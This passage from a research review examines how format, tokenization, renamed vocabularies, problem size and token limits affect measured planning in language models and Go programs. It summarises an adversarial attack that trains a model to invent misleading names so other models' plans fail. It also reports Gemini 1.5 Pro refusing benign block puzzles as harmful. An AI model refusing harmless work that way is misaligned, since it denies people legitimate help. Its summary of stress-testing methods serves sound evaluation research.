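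Three of the weaker models knew the rules but couldn't apply them to a text grid. Given a grid and a move, they predicted the result correctly no more than 30% of the time, but they scored between 89% and 98% when the researchers left out the board and described only the two squares ahead of the player. Tokenization might contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, scored 86% on the grid task when it could reason in writing and 22% when it couldn't, with the same tokenizer both times.

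A test can also be too hard to reveal a reading problem. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to solve Sokoban puzzles in a single answer, it scored only 7.6 points lower with images than with text, because it solved few puzzles either way. On mazes with regular updates, where planning is easier, the gap was 37.7 points. If both scores are close to zero, a small difference between two formats is therefore weak evidence that the format doesn't matter.

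Changing the notation within text can have an equally large effect. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented mazes either as a list of connected cells or as a grid of characters. The table gives accuracy on 50 mazes of five by five cells, without worked examples.

| Model and prompt | List of connections | Character grid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, direct answer | 8% | 34% |
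| Gemini-2.5-Flash, chain of thought | 86% | 34% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5, chain of thought | 78% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini, chain of thought | 30% | 32% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on format-specific methods and lack a general understanding of space. But the list states which cells connect, whereas a model has to work that out from the grid, so it could plan equally well from both formats and still score lower on the grid. The scoring may also have missed some successes, because an answer had to match the reference path exactly and the mazes could contain more than one route.

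The character grid puts each cell in its own quotation marks, with commas between them, so a tokenizer has little chance to merge neighboring cells. Gemini and Claude still did poorly on it. These experiments are good evidence that the form of the input can hide an ability to plan. There is little direct evidence that token boundaries do so, since a new notation or medium changes much more than the boundaries.

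### The dispute over letter strings

Researchers have argued at length about a similar question in analogical reasoning. Most people say that if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on many such problems. Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on familiar alphabetical sequences, so they changed the order of the alphabet.

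Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each problem. On the simplest problems, people did about as well as before, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Across all alphabets, people solved an average of 75% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 45%.

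GPT-4 might not have understood the new alphabets, so Lewis and Mitchell asked it which letter comes after a given one. It was always right, even for letters that had moved. They concluded that the models lack the robust reasoning people use on these problems.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of this criticism. They argued that a solver has to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, which requires counting, and that language models count badly. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. It often used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to, and it then did about as well as people. It did significantly worse without code.

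Lewis and Mitchell deny that the task requires counting. One of their examples uses an alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t n". If "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", the solver needs to notice only that "n" comes right after "t", not that "t" is the ninth letter. They add that running code helped less when the task was to sort a sequence or repair one with a wrong letter.

Millière and Rathkopf favor the counting explanation. They argue that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet, but that this is easier for them because they can look back at the alphabet. Their argument is more convincing for problems that skip a letter, which both GPT-4 and people found harder, than for problems that require only the next letter.

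The code experiment has a weakness that neither side discusses. The prompt for the version without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer. The version with code could write at length, and usually reasoned step by step. The improvement may therefore come from the written reasoning as much as from the counting. Testing a version that could reason in writing but not run code would help separate the two effects.

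Newer models have made part of the dispute obsolete. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested models on one reordered alphabet, with 600 problems for each step size. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the problems with neighboring letters and 97% of those that skip a letter, while GLM-5.3 solved 59% and 30%. So a language model can handle a reordered alphabet, but these results don't explain why GPT-4 failed.

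The results don't fit a general difficulty with counting very well. Qwen3.8-27B solved 63% of the problems that skip a letter, but only 3% of those that required repairing a sequence. Repairs may require more counting, or the model may have misunderstood what kind of change to make. Long and colleagues note that accuracy alone can't identify the cause.

### Words and phrases that look like plans

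Tokenization can also make a model seem to plan when it doesn't. Suppose a model writes "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". Before it writes the first, a representation of the whole word may already cause it to produce "berry" later, and also the "aw" that "berry" needs before it. This meets a literal reading of both conditions for latent planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, even though the model has selected only one word and is spelling it out.

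The same objection applies if a model stores "an accountant" as one unit. Storage can't fully explain Hanna and Ameisen's counterexample, "is 1 dog left". The prompt only states that there were 5 dogs and that 4 went away, so the model has to subtract to get the 1 before it can choose "is 1" over "are 2". A critic could argue that "is 1" is itself short and common enough to be stored, but that would at most explain how the model gets from the number to the verb.

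Strengthening the feature for "accountant" in unrelated stories seldom also produced "an", which suggests that "an accountant" is not stored as a single unit.

It is less clear how much of the noun the model has planned. Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature even if it promoted only the beginning of the word, such as "acc". The beginning is enough to choose between "a" and "an", because that choice depends on the word's first sound. The model could therefore produce the right article before it has planned the whole word.

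Stock phrases are a harder case. In some couplets by the 14B model, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in 100 story openings, and the models often wrote the target word. Only a few continuations were coherent and led up to the word with a fitting phrase, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream", though larger models produced more of them. The researchers see this as possibly an early form of short-range planning, but it could also be recall of a familiar phrase. To tell these apart, one could check whether the model also finds suitable words when the target appears in an unusual phrase.

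### Token positions in internal measurements

Researchers who patch activations have to choose a token, and the same word can be at different positions in different models. Ma and Rui describe this problem at the end of a line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," where Qwen and Llama combine the comma and the line break into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate.

| Model family | Two tokens before the line break | One token before | Line break |
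|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Llama-3 | of | fright | comma and line break |
| Gemma-3 | fright | comma | line break |

A researcher who patched the token just before the line break in every model would replace "fright" in Qwen and Llama but only the comma in Gemma. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the comma had almost no effect on the rhyme, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that this model does not use the rhyme word. Ma and Rui avoided this mistake by patching the word itself, which is one position further back in Gemma.

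Distances measured in tokens have a similar problem. A probe that predicts eight tokens ahead may cover more words in a model with a larger vocabulary, so the same number of tokens may not represent the same amount of lookahead.

The different splits might affect the main result, since the only model that relied on the line break, Gemma-3-27B, belongs to the family with a separate token for it. A separate token can't be sufficient for this reliance, because the smaller Gemma models also have one and did not rely on it. It might still be necessary. A simple way to check would be to repeat the patching on couplets without the comma, so that the line break is more likely to be a separate token in all three families.

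## Renamed, larger and unfamiliar problems

Researchers can also change a planning problem so that it looks less like anything in a model's training data. This creates a distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it is tested on. The shift may affect the names of objects and actions, the size of the problem, or its structure. A model may handle new names well and still fail on larger problems.

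### Blocksworld with and without its names

The block-stacking problems in earlier sections belong to Blocksworld, a standard test in automated planning. A single hand can do four things: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. The hand can pick up or unstack a block only if the hand is empty and the block has nothing on top.

Suppose a red block is on a blue one and a yellow block is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with red at the bottom, yellow in the middle and blue on top. Putting the blue block on the yellow one immediately after moving the red block to the table would achieve part of the goal, but the hand would then have to take the blue block off again to lift the yellow block onto the red one.

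Obfuscation means renaming a problem's objects and actions while keeping its logical structure. The table gives the shortest plan for this problem both with the original names and with the action names of Mystery Blocksworld, the best-known renamed version. The red, blue and yellow blocks become objects a, b and c.

| Step | Original names | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack red from blue | Feast a from b |
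| 2 | Put down red | Succumb a |
| 3 | Pick up yellow | Attack c |
| 4 | Stack yellow on red | Overcome c from a |
| 5 | Pick up blue | Attack b |
| 6 | Stack blue on yellow | Overcome b from c |

The facts have new names too. "On the table" becomes "planet" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". Attacking an object requires, among other things, that the object is "planet" and that there is "harmony", and afterward neither is true. After step 2, it is still tempting to attack b and overcome it from c, but a solver that does this has to undo it before it can attack c. A program that works only from the stated conditions and effects will find the same six steps under either set of names.

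Drew McDermott introduced renamed domains at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs were truly general. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models in *PlanBench*, the benchmark that contains the 600 block problems from earlier sections. It also includes Logistics problems, which involve delivering packages by truck and airplane. PlanBench tests plan writing and related abilities, such as predicting the result of a series of actions. Its obfuscated versions use misleading words or random strings of letters and digits as names.

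The next table combines results from two papers by Valmeekam and colleagues. It gives the number of block problems, out of 600, solved without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Original names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in each version, taking about a quarter of a second per problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on Mystery Blocksworld because it refused to answer and described the requests as harmful. Words such as "attack" probably triggered the refusal, so it isn't evidence about whether the model can plan.

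### The argument that models retrieve plans

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of PlanBench's creators, argues from results like GPT-4's that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval" (*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, 2024). He means that they reconstruct a likely continuation from patterns in their training text, rather than looking up stored plans word for word. He compares this with the interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it may have had to reason, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has practiced on old interview questions.

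The web contains many solutions to block problems and a lot of ordinary text in which people pick something up and then put it down. A model could therefore write plausible plans without working out what each action changes. Renaming removes these familiar sequences but leaves the rules in the prompt, so a model that plans from the rules still has the information it needs.

Three further results on GPT-4 strengthen the argument. A plan marked wrong could still be nearly right, so Valmeekam and colleagues measured how useful GPT-4's plans were by passing them to LPG, a program that repairs a faulty plan until it works. With the original names, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average starting from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 starting from an empty one. With misleading names, it needed 16.1 steps starting from GPT-4's plan, so the plan was no more useful than an empty one.

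Feedback also helped much less. With error reports from a program, GPT-4 solved 5 of 50 Mystery Blocksworld problems it had previously failed, compared with 41 of 50 under the original names.

Finally, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the translation from the misleading names back to the original ones. Language models are good at translating, and GPT-4 solved about a third of the original problems. If it could combine the two abilities, it should have solved nearly as many of the renamed problems, but it solved only 10%.

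*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports a more direct sign of reliance on familiar words. When given an obfuscated block problem, a model tended to ignore the new vocabulary and write the original Blocksworld actions.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4's success at stacking blocks depended heavily on familiar words, but weaker evidence about language models in general. Kambhampati also argued that models get worse when they check their own plans, because they misjudge which plans are valid. But Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on PlanBench's block problems from 49.8% to 89.3% without any outside checker. They had the model check the conditions for each action in its plan and write out the resulting arrangement. So the lower score understated what the model could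 do with the original names.

The results for o1-preview are harder to explain as retrieval. It still solved over half of the problems with misleading words and over a third of those with random strings. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 94% of the original Logistics problems and 52% of the renamed ones. Valmeekam and colleagues, including Kambhampati, accepted that o1 was a different kind of system and called it an "approximate reasoner", unlike the approximate retrievers before it.

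### Newly generated competition tasks

Later models do much better on much harder problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban, elevator scheduling, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Since the tasks were new, no model could have memorized their solutions.

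Each model received the rules and the task in the formal language that planning programs use, together with two solved tasks from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked its plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In the renamed version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

| System | Original names | Random strings |
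|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more of the 360 tasks than the best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, and this lead depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 44 of the sandwich tasks to the planner's 23, but only 16 of the planetary rover tasks to the planner's 31. It also needed far more computing power. Still, Gemini solved 231 tasks renamed with random strings, so it can't be depending on familiar words for most of its success.

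Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost the same number of tasks with the original names, but DeepSeek-R1 lost 64 of them after renaming and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 19. So two models with similar scores on the original tasks can depend on names to very different degrees.

A model might still recognize a famous domain from its rules and recall a strategy for it. Corrêa and colleagues could check for this because Gemini's written reasoning is visible. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight renamed domains and never identified the other four. It identified one, for instance, from rules that described pushing boxes on a grid.

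| Domains | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recognized: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 | 97 |
| Not recognized: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 | 134 |

Gemini lost a net seven tasks in the domains it recognized after renaming and the same number in those it did not. If its success on renamed tasks came from recognition, it should have lost many more in the unrecognized domains. Recognizing Sokoban from its rules, without any telltale names, also takes some abstraction.

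The check could miss a resemblance that Gemini used but never mentioned in its reasoning. The counts are also noisy because Gemini attempted each task only once. In Transport, for example, it solved four more tasks after renaming than before, though random strings are very unlikely to have made the tasks easier.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, 2026) also changes the form of the problem, comparing Blocksworld with a formally equivalent task on a graph, a set of points joined by links. The graph version contains no familiar hints about blocks. Reasoning models still produced plans very close to the shortest possible in both versions, so they were probably not just putting every block on the table first. Bohnet reports evidence for two explanations. The models may simulate a search in their written reasoning, or they may represent the graph internally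 as a kind of map on which they can find a route.

### What a drop after renaming shows

A model may score lower on renamed problems because it relied on familiar words. It may also have a general method that is harder to carry out with new names, because it has to keep track of what each name stands for and copy unfamiliar strings correctly at every step. In that case, the extra work would be an auxiliary factor, and the lower score would at least partly mask the model's competence.

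A model can fail a renamed problem just because it has trouble copying the new names. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on logic problems and tested them with variable names that had never appeared in training. The models had difficulty writing these names, partly because training had pushed the output weights for all unseen tokens toward nearly the same values, so the network could hardly distinguish them when choosing which to write. The models generalized to new names after a combination of changes, including an architectural change that made copying easier. The effect is probably milder in planning tests, where the random strings usually consist of tokens the model has seen.

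Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the predicates and actions renamed. It solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of them, respectively. The shortest plan for each problem stayed the same, so the names caused the drop. The additional failures came from actions that were malformed or that the rules did not allow at that point. A malformed action could be a copying error, while a forbidden one could come from misreading a rule or from bad planning, so the result could reflect either a lack of planning competence or errors in performance.

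*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) compares three kinds of renaming across 35 games. Ordinary dictionary words with unrelated meanings lowered performance the most, and random strings the least. Placeholders such as "term1" and "term2" were in between, perhaps because they are easy to mix up. This suggests that misleading words lower performance beyond the effect of unfamiliarity, which alone should be about equal for any set of unfamiliar names.

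By contrast, o1-preview did better with misleading words (317 successes) than with random strings (224). But for the random strings, Valmeekam and colleagues also replaced the prompt's English description with formal language, so the comparison can't show which kind of name is worse.

#### Names chosen to mislead

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that cause other models to fail, rewarding it whenever a model's plan for the renamed problem did not reach the goal. A conventional solver confirmed that every problem remained solvable. The table gives DeepSeek-R1's success rates on three tasks, two of them set on a grid.

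| Task | Original names | Random words | Names from the trained attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Go to a given object | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |

The score of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not used to train the attacker, fell from 93% to 16% on the door task. These are worst cases by design, so they show how far bad names can lower a score but don't measure how much names usually matter.

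In one of Obadinma and Zhu's setups, the model described the task as an optimization problem and wrote code to find the plan. DeepSeek-R1's success on the door task still fell from 98% to 3%. Since the code did the searching, the model was probably misreading the task.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out the ordinary meaning of each invented name from the rules. It recovered most of the meanings, even for sets of names that had made most of its plans fail. When they rewrote the problems with the names it had recovered, the model solved most of the problems. They conclude that the model can understand the renamed task but struggles to interpret it and plan at the same time.

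The translation restores the familiar words, so a model that only retrieves plans would recover too. The recovery therefore can't show that DeepSeek-R1 plans from the rules. But retrieving a familiar plan doesn't explain how the model worked out the meanings, because it had to infer from the conditions and effects which invented action corresponds to, say, picking something up.

DeepSeek-R1's obstacle seems to be working out the names during planning. GPT-4 failed even when researchers supplied the translation, so it lacked something else, either the ability to plan from the rules or the ability to keep using a translation it had been given.

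#### Reasoning tokens

A model that solves renamed problems by a general method should need more intermediate steps. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit. On the 600 block problems, o1-preview's average time rose from 40 seconds with the original names to 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings.

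This is what one would expect if the method still works but the names add work, and where Gemini ran out of tokens, the limit may have caused the failure. But a model that has no working method can also write a lot. In Obadinma and Zhu's Blocksworld test, DeepSeek-R1's outputs were more than twice as long with the attacker's names as with the original names, although it solved far fewer problems.

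On their task of going to an object, the outputs became shorter. When the attacker's names misled DeepSeek-R1, it also used far fewer expressions that signal a correction, such as "wait", with about 4 per response compared with 61 under the original names. It may have misinterpreted the task without detecting the error. More reasoning is therefore better evidence of a general method when the answers are also correct, as most of Gemini's were. A more direct test would be to raise the token limit and check whether the gap between original and renamed tasks closes.

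A model's internal representations also provide some evidence. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks how a reasoning model represents the renamed actions of Mystery Blocksworld over the course of its chain of thought. The representations gradually became more abstract, encoding an action's role in the problem more than its name. This change would not help a model that depended on the usual associations of "attack" or "feast".

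The drop seems to have different causes in different models. GPT-4 lost nearly everything, including the partial usefulness of its plans, so it had probably relied mostly on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6% of its successes and wrote more to keep the rest, so the new names probably just made the problems harder. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are in between, and their scores alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

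### Larger problems with familiar names

Renaming blocks and adding more of them test different things, because renaming leaves the shortest plan unchanged, while adding blocks usually makes it longer but keeps the familiar words. o1-preview's success rate fell from 97.8% to 23.6% on 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and kept the original names. These problems required at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28.

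So o1-preview did worse on large problems with familiar names than on small problems made of random strings. The retrieval argument can explain this, because long solutions are rarer in training data. A general method with a small chance of error at each step would also fail more often on longer plans, as with the Sokoban corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that a cap on reasoning tokens also limited the model's performance.

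Researchers who want to study the effect of names alone need to keep difficulty fixed. Debnath and colleagues measure difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, and found that a decades-old formula estimates this length well without solving the problem. The formula treats actions as if they never undo anything, so a block stays clear even after another is placed on it, and adds up the estimated number of actions needed to reach each part of the goal. Across three domains, its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true length. Since the formula doesn't take into account what the names mean, it can't predict how much renaming will lower a model's performance.

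Problem size is also less of an obstacle than it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Blocksworld tasks, five more than Scorpion Maidu, and several models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps across the eight domains.

### Familiar names in an unusual structure

A problem can keep its usual names and size but have an unusual structure. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of the small block problems unsolvable by adding a condition to each goal. Most planning exercises have a solution, so a model that has learned what plans usually look like may produce a plan for these problems too.

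Given an impossible goal, o1-preview wrote a full plan in 54% of cases, correctly called the problem unsolvable in 27%, and returned an empty plan without explanation in the remaining 19%. With random strings as names, it recognized only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. This weakness had not been apparent from its high score on ordinary problems.

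Unusual layouts can also make models fail. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, asked DeepSeek V3 to find paths between two rooms on an eight-by-eight grid. Without help it never succeeded, and most of its paths left the grid or went through walls. They then collected its errors on 60 training problems and added a short correction for each kind of step it had got wrong, such as the list of moves available from a particular square. With these corrections, the model solved 89% of new problems.

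This suggests that the model had failed partly because it did not apply the layout in the prompt consistently. But some corrections on the grid also replaced legal moves that led away from the shortest path, so they supplied a little of the planning as well as the rules. In Blocksworld, where accuracy also improved, the corrections concerned only which actions were legal.

### Go programs that lose to encircling attacks

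It is often unclear whether a language model looked ahead at all. This difficulty doesn't arise with Go programs, because their designers built the search in. KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, explores possible continuations before each move. Its neural network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who is winning in the positions the search reaches.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a program trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses could beat it. The most successful strategy was to let KataGo connect its stones in a ring, then surround the ring and capture it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to roughly ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

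KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers' attacking program, after further training, won 65% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that made 4,096 visits per move. The developers added positions from these games too. Another attacker then used a larger and more oblong ring to win 56% of its games against a May 2024 version that made 65,536 visits per move.

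The repairs had some effect, since neither attacker won as often as the original attacker had against the unrepaired program. The researchers think the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But the training taught KataGo to handle particular kinds of rings without removing the general weakness.

The fault is probably more in how the network evaluates positions than in the search. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe, the search will explore few moves that defend it and will treat positions with a doomed ring as good. Examining more positions doesn't help much when the same network evaluates them wrongly too. In Leela's chess puzzles, by contrast, search corrected almost every error, because the sacrifices led to an obvious advantage within a few moves, which was close enough for the search to reach.

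The search is also partly responsible. A program that could explore every continuation would find the capture however badly its network judged the ring, so the attack also requires the capture to be too many moves ahead for the search to reach, or on a line that the search neglects. To separate the two faults, researchers could correct the network's estimates for these positions and leave its move suggestions and the amount of search unchanged. If KataGo then defended the ring, the faulty estimates would be enough to explain its losses.

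## Limits on computation and on the length of the answer

KataGo can examine millions of positions before it moves, but a language model that answers directly has only one forward pass for each token. A language model that reasons in writing can run out of tokens or make one mistake in a thousand steps. Either kind of language model can look a few steps ahead correctly and still fail a long problem.

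### What fits into one forward pass

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so a single pass has 64 successive rounds of processing, however many steps the problem takes. When the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can use it from the first layer on, with another 64 rounds of processing.

Millière and Rathkopf call such a limit a "test-time computational bottleneck" and count it as an auxiliary factor. They cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that transformers cannot solve many sequential problems in one pass, and that each additional token they write can in principle extend what they compute.

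Written steps might help because of the words themselves rather than the extra computation. An experimental model built by Geiping and colleagues separates the two, since it can repeat its internal processing many times without writing anything. In one test sentence, someone making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars has to get larger jars because something is too big. After a few repetitions the model favored "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more it favored "glow sticks". Only the amount of computation had changed, so too little computation had masked the model's ability.

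Models that answer without first writing out their reasoning can fail on surprisingly short tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for certain words. When answering directly, the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reach 80% accuracy with more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

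The number of layers alone doesn't explain the failure at seven words. Sinha and colleagues point out that a network could in theory do this task in parallel. It could add eight numbers in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, and finish after three rounds. The models had enough layers to do this within a pass, but evidently hadn't learned to do it reliably.

### Outcomes that appear only at the end

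If a model planned its whole chain of thought in advance, its early activations might already contain the outcome. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this on twelve tasks, ranging from commonsense questions to competition mathematics. They used the standard Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the tasks. At each token of the reasoning, they tested whether probes could predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

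The parity task gave the clearest result. The model sees a row of digits and has to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times. All the digits are in the prompt, so the answer is fixed before the model writes anything. But with one digit left to count, the probes gave the correct answer a probability of only 51% in both models, which is about chance. Immediately after the model counted the last digit, the probability was 97% in the trained model and 94% in Qwen3-32B, so the probes could clearly read the answer once it was present.

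In another task, arrows connect a set of points in either one large loop or two smaller ones, and the model has to say whether two of the points are in the same loop. Here too, the answer appeared in the activations only after the model had traced a complete path or loop. Without a chain of thought, the models scored close to chance on both tasks.

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "myopic" planning horizon, preparing only the next few steps of a route. Their results are good evidence that the models did not work out these answers in advance, but weaker evidence about planning. Neither task contains a choice that depends on the outcome, so lookahead would not have improved any step. A person adding up a long bill knows what to do next at every point without knowing the total. Similarly, each point in the loop task has only one outgoing arrow, so the model never has to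 choose between routes.

On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the probes could often detect something about the answer within the first few tokens. They were still less accurate than the model was when it answered directly, so Xu and colleagues regard the early signal as a rough impression rather than the product of a plan. They could still use it to decide when to skip the written reasoning. When they did so wherever the signal was confident, Qwen3-32B skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of the commonsense questions and none of the parity problems, with almost no loss of accuracy overall.

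The probes for length support the objection to Dong and colleagues' results that a probe may detect a property of the prompt rather than a plan. The probes predicted the length of the reasoning well on the parity task, where the model counts the digits one at a time. A longer row of digits therefore produces longer reasoning, and a probe only needs to detect the length of the row. The probes did poorly on the loop task, where the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are, which can't be inferred from the length of the prompt.

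### Routes and alternatives in path-finding models

Lookahead matters more when an early choice can lead to a dead end. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small language models to find a path through a network of numbered points. The prompt lists the connections in random order, and the model has to write a path from point 1 to point 2. Each problem has two correct paths and a decoy path, and the three share no intermediate points. In one example, the correct paths are 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2.

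The researchers wanted to know how much the model's processing of the prompt has in common with its later decisions. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ<sub>*a*,*b*</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

If *A* and *B* are unrelated, *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. Activations contain too many numbers to compare directly, so the researchers used a second network to compress them into a limited set of codes, then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together.

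In models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the information shared between the prompt and later decisions fell to a fifth of its initial value by about the tenth token after the first. In the path-finding models, it stayed high. On paths with two intermediate points, the processing of the prompt shared more information with the choice of the second point than with the choice of the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person solving the puzzle backward from the goal.

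They also tested whether a model that writes one correct path has information about the other. They measured how much information the model's processing of the prompt shared with the unused correct path and with the decoy, then divided the first amount by the second. A ratio above 1 means the model represents the unused correct path better than the decoy.

| Training | Points in path | Ratio | Accuracy |
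|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predict the next token | 4 | 7.60 | 92% |
| Predict several tokens | 4 | 6.29 | 88% |
| Predict the next token | 6 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6 | 1.82 | 85% |

Adding two points to the path removed most of the advantage of the unused path. This is the expected result if the model can compare short routes within its activations but largely loses this ability on longer ones. But the researchers calculated the ratios only for problems the model had solved, so the figures can't show whether some of the failures also contained the right route.

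The method measures shared information, not causes. A model might mark every point that connects to the goal, and those marks would distinguish the unused path from the decoy even if the model never evaluated the unused path as an option. To settle this, researchers would have to change the information about one path and see whether the model's first step changes.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

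The best-known argument about long solutions concerns a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of *n* disks, the solver first moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg. The largest disk then moves once, and the smaller ones move back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore

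*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1.

The puzzle requires 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. Small risks of error add up over that many moves, as they did in the Sokoban corridors. The table shows the chance of a flawless answer if every move has the same risk of error.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
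| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | close to 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would thus fail most ten-disk puzzles, even if it knew the method perfectly.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to near zero at around eight disks. Close to that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

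#### Token limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, attributed models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi to the design of the test. Each move takes about ten tokens to write. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for the 12-disk solution, which takes about 41,000, but not the 13-disk solution, which takes about 82,000. In someone else's rerun of the test, a model stopped partway through its list of moves and wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

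Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they reached the token limit. The full list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. He suggests that the models stopped early because they wrongly estimated how many tokens they had left.

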